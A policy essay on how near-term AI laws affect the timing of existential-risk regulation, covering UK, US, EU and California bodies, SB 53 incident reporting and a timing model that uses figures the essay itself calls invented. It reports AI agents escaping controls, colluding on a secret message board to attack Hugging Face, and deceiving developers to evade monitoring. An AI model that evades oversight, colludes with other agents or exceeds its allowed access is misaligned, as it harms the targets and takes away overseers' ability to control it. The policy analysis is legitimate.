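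The institute has since turned some of its attention to nearer harms. In early 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, and a minister told the UK Parliament that the institute would have a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. This work could take experts away from research on loss of control, or it could make the institute's budget easier to defend.

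The institute still can't force a company to hand over a model. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a separate body that researches data and AI, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British approach, including the lack of powers over access to models, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop dangerous systems.

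The government has not agreed to fill these gaps. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law. A respected voluntary institute may make legislation seem less urgent, and Narayan's defence is consistent with that concern. But when Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory independent testing in December, he gave a reason that would apply even without the institute. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he feared British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas.

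The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began in 2023 as a safety institute, and it tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making it the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) explains that the same proposal would write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then preempt the states. Congress could therefore strengthen the agency and stop states from setting stricter rules in a single vote.

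The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal powers of the three agencies. It also depended most on near-term concerns, because its powers come from the chapter that legislators added to a product-safety bill. Near-term laws may be more useful for creating legal powers than for creating expertise, since Europe got its powers with the help of such a law and Britain got its expertise without one, but three agencies are too few to prove this.

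Information that one government collects can also help another. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the AI Act allows European officials to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from European officials what an American company was not obliged to tell them.

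### What SB 53's reporting duties have produced

One purpose of SB 53 was to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a response to a dilemma much like Collingridge's: acting early may entrench ineffective rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. The law makes companies disclose more while officials decide what to do next.

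The public has so far learned very little from the reporting duties. The California Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from the office said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law also did not cover similar escapes disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

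Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena examine whether the attack could have counted as the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack arguably met the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to meet. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or what the incident implies about future risk, until they have details that only a report would give them.

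They would learn little even from a reportable incident. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and some restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that information is only as valuable as the action it leads to, so a report that stays in a state agency with few powers carries most of the burden of reporting and few of the benefits.

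Most of what people know about the attack came from OpenAI and from researchers it chose to admit. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that around 1,200 AI agents had discovered a secret message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI let the researchers examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which a regulator with power to investigate would probably have examined first.

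Some of these weaknesses come from compromises made to get the bill passed. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments made to answer opponents limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm and made companies' summaries of their internal risks confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late changes reduced the number of employees the law protects. Those who qualify can still report more than they could before. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law makes companies' safety duties binding, so employees can now report breaches of them.

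### California's next step

In September 2026, Mission Local asked Newsom's office about critics who thought he should have signed SB 1047. A spokesperson replied that the question left out SB 53, which he had since signed. That is very close to the "regulation fatigue" Dickens describes. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill that same month by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans.

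The resulting recommendations go much further than SB 53. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, proposes that the state set minimum standards and require independent tests during training as well as before release. Under the proposal, the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

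Such a cap would come close to a rule against existential risk, because it could limit what a company builds, including anything the company never releases. For now it is a recommendation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with it.

SB 53 probably helped by giving the state an office responsible for AI incidents, which advised on the recommendations, and laws to amend, roughly as Tokson and colleagues predicted. It did not help by supplying information. The governor's announcement refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests, but the public did not learn of the best-known ones through the law. SB 53 was also about catastrophic risk from the start, so it is weaker evidence of what a law on chatbots or hiring would have contributed.

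A stronger first law might have helped more. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would, "very roughly", have sped up California's AI policy by about two years. The bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and about two years later his officials recommended both measures. This supports Samin's view that it is better to pass the right rule at the start, but only if the governor would have signed it. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is puzzled by writers who want targeted laws on catastrophic risk and then oppose the ones proposed.

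### How much regulation has slowed AI

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how long any regulation has delayed the development of a frontier model. The clearest delays are in people's access to models. Italy's privacy regulator made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023, but OpenAI could keep training models in the United States. Reynolds's fear that British rules would make Britain lose access is also about where companies release their models, not how fast they build them.

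Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. The company did so under its own policy, not because of a law. If a law required such pauses, we could only guess how much time they would add.

A child-safety law probably delays dangerous systems by a few days at most, if engineers have to leave other work to build age checks. Limits on computing power or a long halt to data centre construction could delay them by much more.

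### A timing calculation

Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in 36 months and a rule against existential risk in 42, 6 months too late. Suppose also that a near-term rule delays those systems by 4 months. The table shows how the result depends on what else the near-term rule does. All the numbers are invented.

| Near-term rule | Dangerous systems | X-risk rule | Result | Chance that the x-risk rule comes in time |
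|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months late | 38% |
| Slows AI by 4 months and does nothing else | Month 40 | Month 42 | 2 months late | 46% |
| Also delays the x-risk rule by 9 months | Month 40 | Month 51 | 11 months late | 27% |
| Creates an agency that saves 8 months of work on the x-risk rule | Month 40 | Month 34 | 6 months early | 63% |

To allow for uncertainty, the last column assumes that the x-risk rule could come up to 24 months earlier or later than the table shows, relative to the dangerous systems, and that every date in that range is equally likely. With no near-term rule, the x-risk rule would come between 18 months before the dangerous systems and 30 months after them. Because 18 of those 48 months fall before the systems arrive, the rule has a 38% chance of coming first.

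Let *a* be the number of months by which the near-term rule delays dangerous AI, and *r* the number by which it delays the x-risk rule (negative if it brings that rule forward). The x-risk rule is then 6 + *r* − *a* months late, so the near-term rule helps on timing only if it delays dangerous AI by more than it delays the x-risk rule (*a* > *r*).

For most near-term laws *a* is close to zero, so the effect on timing depends almost entirely on *r*. A child-safety law probably makes the timing worse if it delays an x-risk rule by even one month, and better if it brings the rule forward by a month, perhaps because a senator has learned how chatbots work. Estimates of *r* are very rough. If the former OpenAI employee is right about SB 1047, one law could change the date of later ones by two years, far more than most laws are likely to slow AI.

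The two delays may be linked. Barnett thought governments acted in 2023 mainly because new models impressed them. If legislators respond to what AI can do, a rule that makes powerful systems arrive 4 months later could also make legislators act up to 4 months later, and the full 4 months would erase the whole gain.

### Whether anyone uses the extra time

Extra time before dangerous systems arrive helps little unless people use it. Ritchie and colleagues note that the British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced AI development. More than two years later, it has an expert institute and a list of gaps from Parliament, and its business secretary is arguing against compulsory tests. Another 4 months would probably make little difference unless the government changed its mind. California, by contrast, went from SB 53 to proposals for emergency shutdowns in about 14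 months.

A rule that only delays a release also gives companies time to keep improving the model in-house. Safety researchers can use the same months to study existing systems, but they may have less reason to hurry if the law leads everyone to expect no further rules. DuPont, for example, stopped looking for substitutes for CFCs in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

A month gained shortly before dangerous systems arrive is probably more useful than a month gained now, because researchers could study systems more like the dangerous ones and legislators would have stronger evidence. The tests that Dickens wants could help time the delay. A law could let companies continue as usual until a model showed a specified ability, such as evading its developer's monitoring, and then require them to stop training more capable models for six months. Someone would still have to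 decide beforehand how to use those six months.
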